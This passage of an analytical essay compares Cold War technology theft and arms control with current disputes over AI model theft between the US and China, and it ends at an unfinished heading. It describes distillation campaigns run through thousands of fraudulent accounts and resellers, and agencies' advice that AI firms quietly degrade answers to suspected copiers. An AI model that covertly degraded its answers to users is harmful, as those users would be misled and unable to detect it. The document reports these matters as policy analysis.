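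The logic is close to Weiss's. A copier who trains on spoiled answers gets a worse model, and one who only fears them has to spend time and money checking. The agencies published their advice, so they are presumably counting on some of that fear. They also wrote that the Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures. A copier can test computer code by running it, but a slightly worse legal argument is much harder to spot.

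The CIA knew from Vetrov's documents what the KGB wanted and who was collecting it, whereas an AI company has to guess from patterns of use whether a customer is copying its model. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the agencies meant companies to degrade answers in "high-confidence" cases and to inform legitimate researchers. But The Next Web points out that any ordinary customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

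The 2026 advice is also much milder, since weakening an answer is less drastic than building a machine to break down. But a developer that went further and planted hidden faults could not control where they ended up. Like the CIA's rigged chips, they might reach military systems, where a malfunction during a crisis could endanger both countries.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The Soviet Union also got technology from companies that broke export law. In deals made in 1981 and 1983, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviets eight milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. COCOM banned the sale of such machines if they could cut along more than two axes. These had five or nine, so the sellers described them to their governments as simpler equipment, according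 to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Because the owners of the technology sold it for profit, this was an illegal export rather than a theft.

The harm done by Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviet Union is uncertain. King's College London cites estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of the press, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year.

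Americans directed most of their anger at Japan, an ally, and it did not delay the arms talks with Moscow. On 18 September 1987 President Ronald Reagan cited the sale as a "graphic" example of damage to Western security (Reagan Library, 1987). The same day he announced that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in principle on a treaty to abolish a class of nuclear missiles.

### Why theft did not prevent the treaties

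President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The agreements are weak evidence of whether a government will sign an arms treaty with a country it knows is stealing its technology, because Line X, the KGB's operation to steal Western technology, was new and Washington had not yet discovered its scale.

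The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it that December, banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By then the Americans had had the Farewell dossier for six years. Reagan had responded to the dossier in January 1983 with a directive on relations with Moscow. Weiss describes the directive as calling for both better protection of technology and negotiations where an agreement would serve American interests. The Soviets walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 because new American missiles were arriving in Europe, not because their spies had been expelled.

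Both governments could tolerate the theft partly because it did not stop them from checking compliance with the treaties. The 1972 agreements limited large objects that satellites could photograph, such as missile silos, submarines and the big radars used in missile defence. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A silo took many months to build, so a satellite would probably find a new one long before it could change the military balance. In 1983 American satellites found a radar in Siberia whose location broke the ABM Treaty. American analysts could identify the violation without knowing how the radar worked, and the Soviet government eventually admitted it.

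Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty travelled on trucks, which made satellites less reliable for monitoring them. The two governments therefore agreed to inspections, which Moscow had long resisted as a cover for spying. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory they could X-ray a container to measure the missile inside without opening it. Each country could remove the warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so inspectors did not see the most sensitive parts. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

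Concern about espionage affected the terms of the INF Treaty. In August 1987 the Reagan administration dropped its demand for inspections at almost any suspect site, partly because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors inside sensitive American facilities. Protecting those facilities meant accepting narrower inspections, but the treaty survived because counting missiles did not require wider ones.

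The 1972 agreements also did not restrict most improvements in weapon quality. SALT I did not limit accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, so Soviet spies could steal American guidance technology without breaking the agreement. Theft may well have sped up the competition in quality, but it did not increase the number of Soviet launchers, which SALT I did limit.

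### What AI lacks

An AI agreement would have to limit what a model can do or the training that produces it, and satellites cannot observe either. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or running a shopping website. Chips are the nearest equivalent to missile launchers because inspectors could count them, but counting them would not detect better training methods, including stolen ones.

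During the Cold War, spies also mostly stole things that the treaties did not limit. Stolen model weights, however, would themselves be the system that an AI treaty forbids, so a state with enough chips to run them would not need to build anything that satellites could detect.

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than missile inspectors, who could check a missile's size without seeing its guidance system. They could learn little about what a model can do from the size of its file, so they would probably have to test the model or examine its training. That could bring them close to the secrets its owner wants to protect, unless researchers find methods that reveal less.

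## The alleged Chinese theft of a US warhead design and the end of laboratory cooperation, 1995-2000

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began a small programme of joint work, some of it on verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but nobody has shown that any of them leaked through the programme.

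### What the Cox Report alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee took up spying at the nuclear laboratories late in its inquiry. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, its staff learned only in mid-October that China had obtained design information about the W88 warhead, and the committee heard testimony about it at two hearings. The committee finished a classified report on 3 January 1999 and released a censored version on 25 May.

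The W88 is a compact thermonuclear warhead for the missiles on American Trident submarines. Small warheads allow a country to fit several on one missile, or to put one on a missile light enough to move by truck, which is hard for an enemy to find and destroy. The Cox committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles. It also alleged that China had stolen designs for the neutron bomb, which is meant to kill more by radiation than by blast. The committee believed the thefts had saved China years of work and given it design information "on a par with our own". It thought China's 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, were too few to develop advanced warheads without help.

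The main public evidence was a Chinese document marked secret, which an informant brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained design information on the W88 and technical details of other warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, though its analysts still judged the American design information to be genuine. Nobody has explained why China would reveal its own spying. One speculative theory was that Beijing hoped to start a spy scare that would damage the American nuclear programme.

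The committee also described one proven case. Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a 1985 visit to China. The information concerned laser experiments that imitate nuclear explosions in miniature, not the W88.

### What the evidence supported

The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), published that April, reported the intelligence agencies' own finding that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. This had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid dead ends, according to the statement. But China had also learned from scientific contacts, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each had contributed. A senior official told reporters that the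 agencies could not determine how much China had obtained (Los Angeles Times, 1999). The agencies saw no sign that the spying had yet modernised China's deployed missiles. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with their assessment.

The agencies were confident that China had spied successfully, but did not know what it had taken, from where, or how much the information had helped it. In July 1999, the Chinese government rejected the Cox Report's allegations one by one and maintained that China had developed its neutron bomb on its own.

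The most detailed American criticism came that December from a Stanford University group. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, objected that the committee made sweeping claims without showing how much China had learned on its own or from public sources. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos during the Second World War, wrote the chapter on warheads. He did not find the "on a par" claim credible, because Chinese weapons were less advanced than American ones by almost every measure. China had tested a device that might use principles similar to the W88's, but it was apparently larger, and nobody had produced evidence that its design came from stolen information. The committee had also wrongly stated that the United States never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. According to the Congressional Research Service's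 *China's Technology Acquisitions*, committee member John Spratt called the "on a par" claim "a reach".

Panofsky also argued that even the worst case would not matter much militarily. China had about twenty missiles that could reach the United States. Smaller warheads would mainly let China put missiles on trucks, and he thought a Chinese force that could survive an attack would make a crisis less dangerous.

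His criticism of the committee's evidence has held up better than his reassurance. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) draws on recent research into China's nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996. Those tests proved the principles for lighter warheads and later made multiple-warhead missiles possible. China now has perhaps 600 warheads. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, agrees with the Jeremiah panel that China probably used American secrets to inform its own designs and did not copy a warhead outright. He adds that it is still not publicly known how much the secrets helped.

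### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, looked for the source of the W88 leak by listing people who had worked on the warhead and had also travelled to China or met Chinese scientists. By the spring of 1995 it had identified a suspect at Los Alamos. But Johnston and colleagues point out that W88 information had also circulated elsewhere in the weapons complex, in the Defense Department and among its contractors, so the source may never have been on the list. The Congressional Research Service (2000) reports that critics in Congress and elsewhere also thought the investigation was too narrow.

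On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee for "serious security violations". In December prosecutors charged him with moving huge amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but not with espionage or with giving anything to China. They still persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail, arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance.

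In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. That September the New York Times admitted it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources.

Lee had broken important rules, and Hecker considers the single count to which he pleaded guilty too mild for "egregious" violations that went on for years. But the plea did not explain how information about the W88 had reached China, and investigators never established who had passed it on. Although the government could prove only that Lee had mishandled data, it suspected him of spying and jailed him before trial as though he might give China the secrets of the American arsenal. Hecker writes that nobody has since proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos that made headlines in 1999.

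### What the laboratories did together

American and Chinese weapons scientists had been in contact since the late 1970s, and the Americans learned from it too. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and took home rock samples with his hosts' permission. Information American visitors gathered about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

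In 1995, three American laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began a formal exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The US government wanted China to join a test ban and was worried about possible Chinese nuclear transfers to Pakistan. Chinese weapons scientists had little experience of arms control, because China had stayed out of the negotiations in which American and Soviet scientists had taken part for decades.

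The programme was small, and the American government watched it closely. At its peak it funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and each country covered its own costs. Officials from several American agencies approved every topic. Counterintelligence officers checked the visitors, who could enter classified areas only for courtesy calls at the director's office.

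The exchange program's largest project was on safeguarding nuclear material, which means keeping an exact account of a site's plutonium and enriched uranium and preventing anyone from removing them. In July 1998 the United States and China demonstrated a complete system at a civilian institute near Beijing, in a vault-like room containing real nuclear material. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) reports that the Chinese provided the measuring instruments and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

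Work on verification was harder to arrange. The scientists began comparing methods for tracing airborne radioactive material back to its source, which could help detect a secret test. In 1996 the Americans also proposed that the two countries jointly analyse the shock waves from mining explosions, so that monitors would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined. Prindle reports that the institute feared the data would let outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been, an example of the transparency-security trade-off.

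By late 1998 the obstacle seemed to be shrinking. The programme's joint steering committee had identified seismic work with the same institute as a next step, and it planned to discuss a practice inspection for the test ban and ways to verify that countries had stopped producing bomb material.

### How the exchange ended

In February 1999, the month after the White House released some of the Cox committee's conclusions, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. Another Chinese institute postponed an American visit. Sha Zukang, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence would inflame passions further. China then broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and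 members of Congress also strongly discouraged contact. The cancellations began three months before the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May, which made relations worse.

The Cox committee had portrayed laboratory visits as opportunities for Chinese spying. Its best example was an American scientist who, pressed by Chinese colleagues during an exchange, gave an analogy that revealed part of the answer to a weapons problem. The danger was real, but Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the 1990s programme had helped China's weapons work. Marco Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchange, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and had reason to defend the programme. But the dates support him on the W88. The CIA received the Chinese document in 1995, and the programme held its first workshops in 1996, so any scientific contacts that leaked the W88 information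 must have been earlier ones.

The Jeremiah panel had advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately and to consider their possible benefits for safety and non-proliferation. Hecker says the government, and Congress in particular, ignored this advice. The United States lost one of its few sources of insight into China's nuclear weapons complex, and the early discussions about verifying a test ban ended.

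### Stolen designs and the test ban vote

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear test explosions and set up a worldwide monitoring system, according to Kimball's *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (1999). The United States and China both signed it in 1996. US ratification needed 67 Senate votes. On 13 October 1999, less than five months after the Cox Report became public, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*.

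Both sides of the test ban debate could use the allegations. To opponents, they suggested that China could not be trusted to keep a ban that was hard to verify. Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire said he was not prepared to trust China, North Korea, Iran and others, and that the United States could not verify what they were doing. The Cox committee had already said that China might still be conducting very small underground tests. It had also argued that a test ban made stolen American computer codes more valuable to China, because a country that cannot test its weapons has to simulate them.

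Panofsky drew the opposite conclusion, calling the treaty's entry into force the "optimum protection" against China's use of stolen designs, because a new type of warhead would need testing before anyone could rely on it. Agnew made a similar point about the codes, arguing that no responsible designer would put a weapon into service based on foreign software, since it would be incomplete and might contain deliberate faults.

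Panofsky's argument is the stronger one for any design that China had not tested by 1996. Rejecting the treaty could not recover the stolen information, and it removed an obstacle to testing weapons based on that information. But the ban came too late to stop China from using American secrets in its earlier tests. Hecker thinks that without further tests, China would still find it difficult, if not impossible, to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s.

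The allegations probably did not decide the vote. They gave opponents another reason to distrust China, but most opponents already had reasons to vote no. The treaty fell 19 votes short, mostly along party lines, and the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* calls both the debate and the vote highly partisan. Republican opponents said they had rejected a flawed treaty but still supported the American moratorium on testing, according to the International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). Many also doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, an objection unrelated to Chinese spying.

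The spy scandal damaged verification more directly. Plans for joint seismic work had collapsed eight months before senators argued about whether anyone could check China's compliance. That work would not have settled the argument, but it might have taught American scientists more about the background tremors from which they would have to distinguish a Chinese test.

### Why the weapons laboratories did not resume work

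In late 2003, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, Linton Brooks, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in China's nuclear weapons programme, wanted the letter to state that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had persuaded too many officials that only China had gained from the cooperation.

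Qian had personal reasons to insist. The Chinese media had widely reported the American allegations, and Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker that even friends and relatives seemed to believe their life's work was copied. They felt that a letter without the word "beneficial" would let the accusation stand. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration met Qian's conditions. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang had called for restarting the exchange between weapons laboratories with less sensitive work, but it has not resumed. China's weapons scientists meanwhile kept working with Russia's.

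Some contacts recovered. American laboratories helped Chinese civilian institutes secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and Chinese weapons scientists attended workshops run by Stanford University, which the suspension did not cover. These meetings dealt mainly with nuclear terrorism and the security of nuclear material, and did not restore the laboratories' joint work on verifying a test ban.

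An accusation of theft can end the technical contacts that verification depends on, even if nobody proves that those contacts leaked anything. China and the United States took about twenty years to get from the first Chinese visits to Los Alamos to a plan for joint seismic work, and the plan collapsed within weeks. Any technical exchange on AI between the two countries would face the same risk, particularly if it ran through laboratories that one government accuses the other of stealing from.

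## The 2015 US-China agreement against commercial cyber theft

In September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that the American and Chinese governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for their own industries. The agreement limited theft itself, unlike the SALT and INF treaties, which limited weapons but not spying. Known Chinese intrusions into Western networks fell steeply, but the fall had begun more than a year before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise.

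### The pressure on Beijing

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that traced years of cyber theft against companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant, suggests that this publicity gave the US government the political support to confront China. FireEye was praising its own subsidiary's work, but the claim is plausible.

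The American position weakened within months, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American spying, some of which appeared to show that the NSA had collected information on foreign businesses. The US government answered that it did not spy to help its own companies, and in 2014 Obama put that rule into a presidential directive. Baker (2025) points out in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* that the directive still allowed American agencies to steal a foreign company's secrets to inform government policy, or to catch the company paying bribes or evading sanctions. Baker was once the NSA's chief lawyer and now favours loosening the rule.

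In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged employees of a foreign government with commercial hacking. The officers stayed in China, so no court has tested the charges. That August the department charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on American military aircraft, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

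In mid-2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had copied its personnel records, including security-clearance files, on more than 20 million people. American officials suspected China. But the theft looked like traditional espionage, since such records help a spy service find people to recruit and are of little use to a manufacturer.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of foreign hackers and trade-secret thieves. Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service. Xi therefore had a strong reason to settle the matter before he arrived.

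### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) of 25 September, each government committed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same wording.

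The promise was narrow and did not cover a company that hacked a competitor without its government's knowledge, or a government that bribed an engineer to carry out documents. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Chinese programmes that recruited foreign experts and scientists, and lists employees of General Electric and Coca-Cola among the cases of theft from inside American companies.

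The wording about intent excluded even more kinds of theft. A government could still hack an aircraft maker to improve its own air force, or copy another country's personnel records, because neither theft was meant to help a company compete. The American directive had made the same distinction, so the United States was asking China to accept a rule that the United States said it already followed.

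The agreement included no inspections or penalties. The two governments promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with hacking cases, a ministerial meeting twice a year to review those answers, and a hotline for disputes. At a joint news conference, Obama said the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions" and kept sanctions as an option (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi said confrontation over cyberspace was not the right choice for either country.

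The two governments made a broader but weaker statement the same day, in a separate White House document on economic relations. It said that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property to benefit their companies, by hacking or any other means, and that companies, too, should not use "illegal methods" to gain commercially from technology.

### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, which studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It used its investigations of break-ins and its monitoring of customers' systems to count successful remote entries into victims' networks, which it called network compromises. Over nearly three and a half years, starting in early 2013, it found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

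FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked some 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

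FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had no obvious reason to invent a decline in break-ins. But it could count only those it detected, mostly at its own customers. Its total also included government victims and spying for national security, which the agreement did not prohibit.

The individual cases are ambiguous too. In April and May 2016 three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and collected files on navigation software, probably to steal them. Such software has both military and commercial uses. FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify such cases with confidence unless it knew how the thief used the data.

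### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity.

American pressure fits the dates better, because the five officers were indicted in May 2014. FireEye attributed the fall partly to the indictments, the threat of sanctions and public reports on Chinese hacking, and partly to Xi, who was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private purposes. The largest reorganisation, which put the army's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to explain how the fall began. But Xi had taken personal charge of cyber policy in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign had started even earlier.

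Baker suspects that army hackers had been selling stolen secrets to Chinese companies and letting the highest bidder choose their targets. On this theory, American complaints made Xi look into what the army was stealing, and he moved the work to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, because he worried about corruption. Baker admits he may be wrong. Lawfare, the American national security website that published his article, had earlier offered a similar reading of FireEye's report, attributing the outcome less to American "coercion" than to "cooperation" that suited Xi's own plans.

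Some of the decline may have come from hackers switching targets. Reuters quoted a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky who had seen a surge of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups whose tools used Chinese-language characters. One of these groups had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies to concentrate on officials in Russia and other former Soviet countries.

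The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect, though FireEye found only limited evidence of this. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them, but another used the same tools for two years, and FireEye saw no sign of a coordinated change in methods. A change that worked perfectly would leave no sign, so hacking probably fell by less than the count did.

Most likely, American pressure and Xi's own reforms together caused the decline in Chinese commercial cyber theft, and the agreement formalized a change that Xi already had reasons to make. The agreement may have helped keep thefts down for a while, since a new wave would have embarrassed him personally.

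### Accusations and denials

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign appeared to violate the 2015 commitment. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and said the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets. Neither man has stood trial.

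Baker quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who wrote in 2018 that Chinese state-sponsored commercial theft "never came close to ceasing". This is compatible with FireEye's count, since 13 active groups, though far fewer than 60, still amount to substantial activity. Baker adds that China has not renewed its pledge, nor has the G20 group of large economies, which adopted a similar one in 2015. Shedd (2026), a former acting head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in June 2026 that economic theft had become Chinese state policy.

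Many of the larger figures in this debate do not show whether China stole less after the September 2015 agreement. One widely used list from a Washington think tank contains 224 incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology, but that total combines the years before and after the agreement. The Chinese government's blanket denials are no more informative, because it also denied the earlier thefts.

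By 2026 the United States was moving away from its own commitment under the agreement. On 8 September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that American agencies were spying more broadly on China. According to *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, he argued that because the competition with China was economic, the knowledge of Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies could count as intelligence.

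China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States was trying to "blur the boundaries between competition and security", in the words of Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). In the full statement, which Xinhua carried in Chinese, the ministry cited Obama's 2014 directive and a 2022 order by President Joe Biden that repeated the restriction, and accused Washington of ignoring its own rules.

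Whether spying on Chinese companies breaks the 2015 promise depends on what an agency does with the secrets. In December 2026 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials, that the CIA had begun giving leading American AI companies secret intelligence on China's AI work to help them keep their lead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the newspaper's view that the briefings "appear to break" with the old policy. The Post could not establish which companies were taking part or how much they received, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China's AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), and the CIA declined to comment. Nobody has shown publicly that the briefings include trade secrets that American agencies obtained by hacking, but if they do, the United States is breaking its 2015 promise.

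### Whether the same bargain could cover AI

The 2015 agreement worked, as far as it did, by separating theft for companies from theft for national security. That distinction is hard to apply to a frontier model, which is both a commercial product and a military asset. The same weights can be used to answer customers' questions, write software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A government that stole them could say it wanted them for defence, and this might be true at the time. If it passed them to a favoured company a year later, the victim would have trouble proving that the government had intended this from the start.

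Both governments would also be tempted to define security broadly for their own spying and narrowly for their rival's. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) that the American ban made sense when governments produced most of the technology that mattered for security. Now that private companies produce it, he wants the ban lifted, with rules to prevent favouritism. A Chinese official could use the same argument to defend stealing from American AI companies.

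Distillation fits the 2015 wording even less well, because it involves no break-in and may not count as "theft" or an "illegal method". The agreement also covered only governments that "knowingly support" a theft. American agencies alleged in September 2026 that the Chinese government was likely aware of distillation, but awareness would not prove support.

A new agreement could avoid the problem of intent by banning the two governments from copying each other's model weights for any purpose, while leaving their agencies free to spy on how capable those models are. This rule would be clearer and would preserve the kind of spying that can reassure a government about its rival. But both countries would have to give up far more than they did in 2015, when neither agreed to stop stealing what it wanted for its armed forces.

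Compliance with a similar agreement on AI theft would be hard to judge, even though it could be monitored without letting foreign inspectors into laboratories. FireEye monitored the 2015 promise from the victims' networks. That method suits a promise about thousands of ordinary secrets, where a 90 per cent fall in break-ins is a real gain. But a single undetected copy of a frontier model could give the thief most of what it wanted, so a low number of detected break-ins would not be reassuring.

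The United States can still threaten sanctions to back an agreement. Congress passed a law in 2022 authorizing sanctions over trade-secret theft, and the Treasury announced the first ones under it in early 2026, according to Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. American officials have since also proposed sanctions over distillation.

China might also have more to gain from a deal than it did in 2015. Baker notes that a ban on stealing technology favours the country with more technology worth stealing, which is why few countries accepted the US rule. China has more secrets to protect as its AI companies improve and the CIA openly targets them. But the United States would have to give up spying that it has only just begun to defend in public.

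## American accusations of AI theft against China, 2024-2026

Between March 2024 and September 2026, American accusations of AI theft widened from one Google engineer to six of China's best-known AI companies. An American court found that the engineer had stolen trade secrets, though the judge saw too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. The Chinese companies are accused of distillation, and the American companies and agencies that accused them hold most of the evidence.

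### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to hire him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the files as covering the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. The files did not include a finished model, but they did include chip designs, some of which Google hoped would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

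He founded a company in Shanghai in 2023. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, writing that he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

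When the FBI's case became public in March 2024, Ding faced four counts of trade-secret theft (Tucker 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

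On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions. In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The sentencing guidelines had recommended at most six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

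The talent programme is the closest thing to a government connection in public accounts of the case. Chinese companies would have gained from Ding's theft, and the government might have gained through them, but the law required proof of what Ding intended or knew.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it under the 2022 law on trade-secret theft. That law covers anyone who takes part in, supports or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government is involved.

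### What the AI companies disclosed

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each announced that outsiders had tried to distil its models. Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reported in April.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total.

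Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It wrote that the developers had therefore used resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. It identified the developers from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

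The MiniMax evidence is the most persuasive, because Anthropic was observing the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a new model, but probably wouldn't concentrate 13 million exchanges on the few skills that Anthropic considers Claude's best.

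Anthropic published a summary but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the three companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argued that rapid Chinese progress did not show those limits had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its counts of the developers' queries to Claude cannot establish this dependence, because a developer might use the answers to train a model, to test one, or not at all.

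Anthropic described some foreign developers as subject to Chinese Communist Party control, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the copying.

### The White House memorandum

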